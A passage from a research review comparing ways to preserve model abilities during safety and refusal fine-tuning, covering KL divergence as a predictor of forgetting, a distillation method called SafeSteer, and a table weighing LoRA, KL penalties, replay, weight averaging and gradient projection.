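An intervention supports the correlation. SFT on correct labels calculated to move the network's outputs least caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So SFT need not cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning, provided that its target answers are close to what the model already gives.

The evidence is weaker in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry and tool use with dozens of settings, and KL divergence predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71. They attribute the lower figure to noise in their estimates. Chen and colleagues report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments.

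The results favour output distance over the size of the weight change as a predictor, but the researchers didn't test the number of weights trained. They also couldn't test rank, because every algorithm produced full-rank updates. The best evidence on the number of weights comes from Lee and colleagues' work on adapters for reasoning models. Qwen3-1.7B lost far more reasoning ability after training on another model's answers than after training on its own, even though the number of trainable weights was the same. A change in output distance could explain the difference, but the comparison doesn't establish this.

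A direct test would be to train adapters and full models until they reached the same KL divergence and the same score on the new task, then compare what they had forgotten. If they had forgotten equally, freezing would help only by limiting how far the outputs move, and a developer could get the same benefit in other ways.

Refusal training may also be an awkward case for the rule. A model that refuses a certain request 1% of the time and must learn to refuse it 99% of the time has to move by a KL divergence of at least 4.5 on that request, whatever method the developer uses. Much of this change is the purpose of the training, so the developer can reduce only the unnecessary part, such as changes in the wording of refusals or in the answers to harmless requests.

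### Distillation on a few safety tokens

*SafeSteer* is designed to remove that unnecessary part. It uses on-policy distillation, in which the model in training (the student) writes an answer and a teacher model provides target probabilities for each next token. The student is trained to match these by minimising reverse KL over only 50 tokens connected with refusal, so the loss doesn't directly penalise differences in the probabilities of other tokens.

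The teacher is the starting model with a refusal direction added to its activations, an intervention that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied. This makes it refuse every request, even harmless ones. To select the 50 safety tokens, Li, An and colleagues had the teacher refuse 160 harmless requests and compared its token probabilities with the starting model's. At each of the first few positions, they gave one vote to each of the 200 tokens whose probabilities had risen most in proportion, then kept the 50 tokens with the most votes. For Qwen2.5-7B, these tokens included words such as "illegal" and "harmful".

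Training used only 100 harmful prompts, plus the 160 harmful and 160 harmless ones needed to build the teacher. In the table, the safety columns show the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over seven tests. The ability columns show the average score on five tests of knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and programming.

| Model | Harmful requests, before | After | General ability, before | After |
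|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87 | 0.91 | 71.68 | 71.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59 | 1.48 | 68.90 | 69.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26 | 4.06 | 63.61 | 62.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75 | 3.54 | 63.64 | 63.18 |

All four models were already fairly safe, so these tests left little room for improvement. Llama-3-8B became only 0.2 points safer and lost 0.5 points of ability, a poor trade if both changes are real. The Qwen models did better, losing most of their remaining unsafe answers while their general ability stayed almost unchanged. The main results include no test of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, which is a serious omission because the method's teacher refuses everything.

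Restricting the loss to safety tokens seemed to matter. When the researchers applied it to the whole vocabulary instead, the average of the mathematics and programming scores fell by 3.9 points for Llama-3.2-3B and by 0.4 for Qwen3-4B. Li, An and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a model that can already refuse, so it suits chat models and not purely pre-trained ones. They tested no model above 10 billion parameters and did not include LoRA among their baselines.

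### Combining these methods with a frozen model

Most of these methods work with an adapter, and researchers have tested several of the combinations. Averaging is the simplest case. For LoRA,

(1 − α)W + α(W + BA) = W + αBA

so averaging with the starting model is the same as reducing the adapter's strength. *PEFT-Arena* found that shrinking finished adapters recovered general ability after training on mathematics. This makes averaging almost free for any developer who already uses LoRA, and it can be tried on a safety adapter without retraining.

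A KL penalty also works well with an adapter, because the adapter removes the need for a second copy of the model. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer trained LoRA with and without such a penalty and found similar win rates. Lin and colleagues mention in passing that LoRA may reach a higher reward than full fine-tuning in PPO, because full fine-tuning can collapse before it reaches its best result. Sliwa and colleagues found with LaLoRA that penalties on the adapter's weights can also help preserve ability.

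An adapter may add little when training is on-policy. In the *PEFT-Arena* experiments with reinforcement learning, Qwen's general score rose with or without frozen weights. In refusal training with full fine-tuning, Xie and colleagues recovered most of the lost reasoning ability by rewriting the training answers in the model's own words. QLoRA did even better, though at a lower learning rate. An adapter may therefore still help when the model is trained with SFT on answers it generated.

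There is less evidence for combining replay or projection with freezing. Lee and colleagues included ordinary answers to harmless questions in their adapters' training data, which is a form of replay, but Mou and colleagues tried general data only with full fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues tested projection only on models with every weight trainable. Applying projection to a LoRA adapter would remove most of its memory overhead, because the reference gradients would need entries only for the adapter's weights.

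The table compares the methods as additions to ordinary alignment training. A developer who keeps a copy of the starting weights can undo any of them, so the reversibility column describes whether they can be undone in other ways.

| Method | Data needed | Compute | Reversibility | Evidence on retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing with LoRA | None extra | Less memory than full fine-tuning | Remove the adapter or reduce its strength | Large benefits in some safety experiments, losses in others |
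| KL penalty | None extra | Starting model scores every answer | Saved copy only | Worse than averaging in Lin and colleagues' PPO test; little effect in most of Chen and colleagues' runs |
| Replay | Pre-training text or general examples | 2.2 times the training time in Sun and colleagues' test | Saved copy only | Strong in InstructGPT; lost to averaging on two of three kinds of task; weakened safety in two studies |
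| Weight averaging | None | Almost none | Adjust α at any time if both sets of weights are available | Best frontier against nearly all rivals on a 3-billion-parameter model; modest gains after safety SFT |
| Gradient projection | About 200 examples for each protected ability | 1.6 times the training time, plus memory for the reference gradients | Saved copy only | Best results in its developers' own tests; a related method barely improved safety elsewhere |
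| Training selected parts | Examples of old tasks, to find what to protect | Less memory than full fine-tuning | Restore only the parts that changed | Good in small networks; little direct evidence from alignment |
| On-policy training | Prompts, with a reward or a teacher | Model writes new answers during training | Saved copy only | Strong on knowledge, arithmetic and science tasks; promising but limited for safety |
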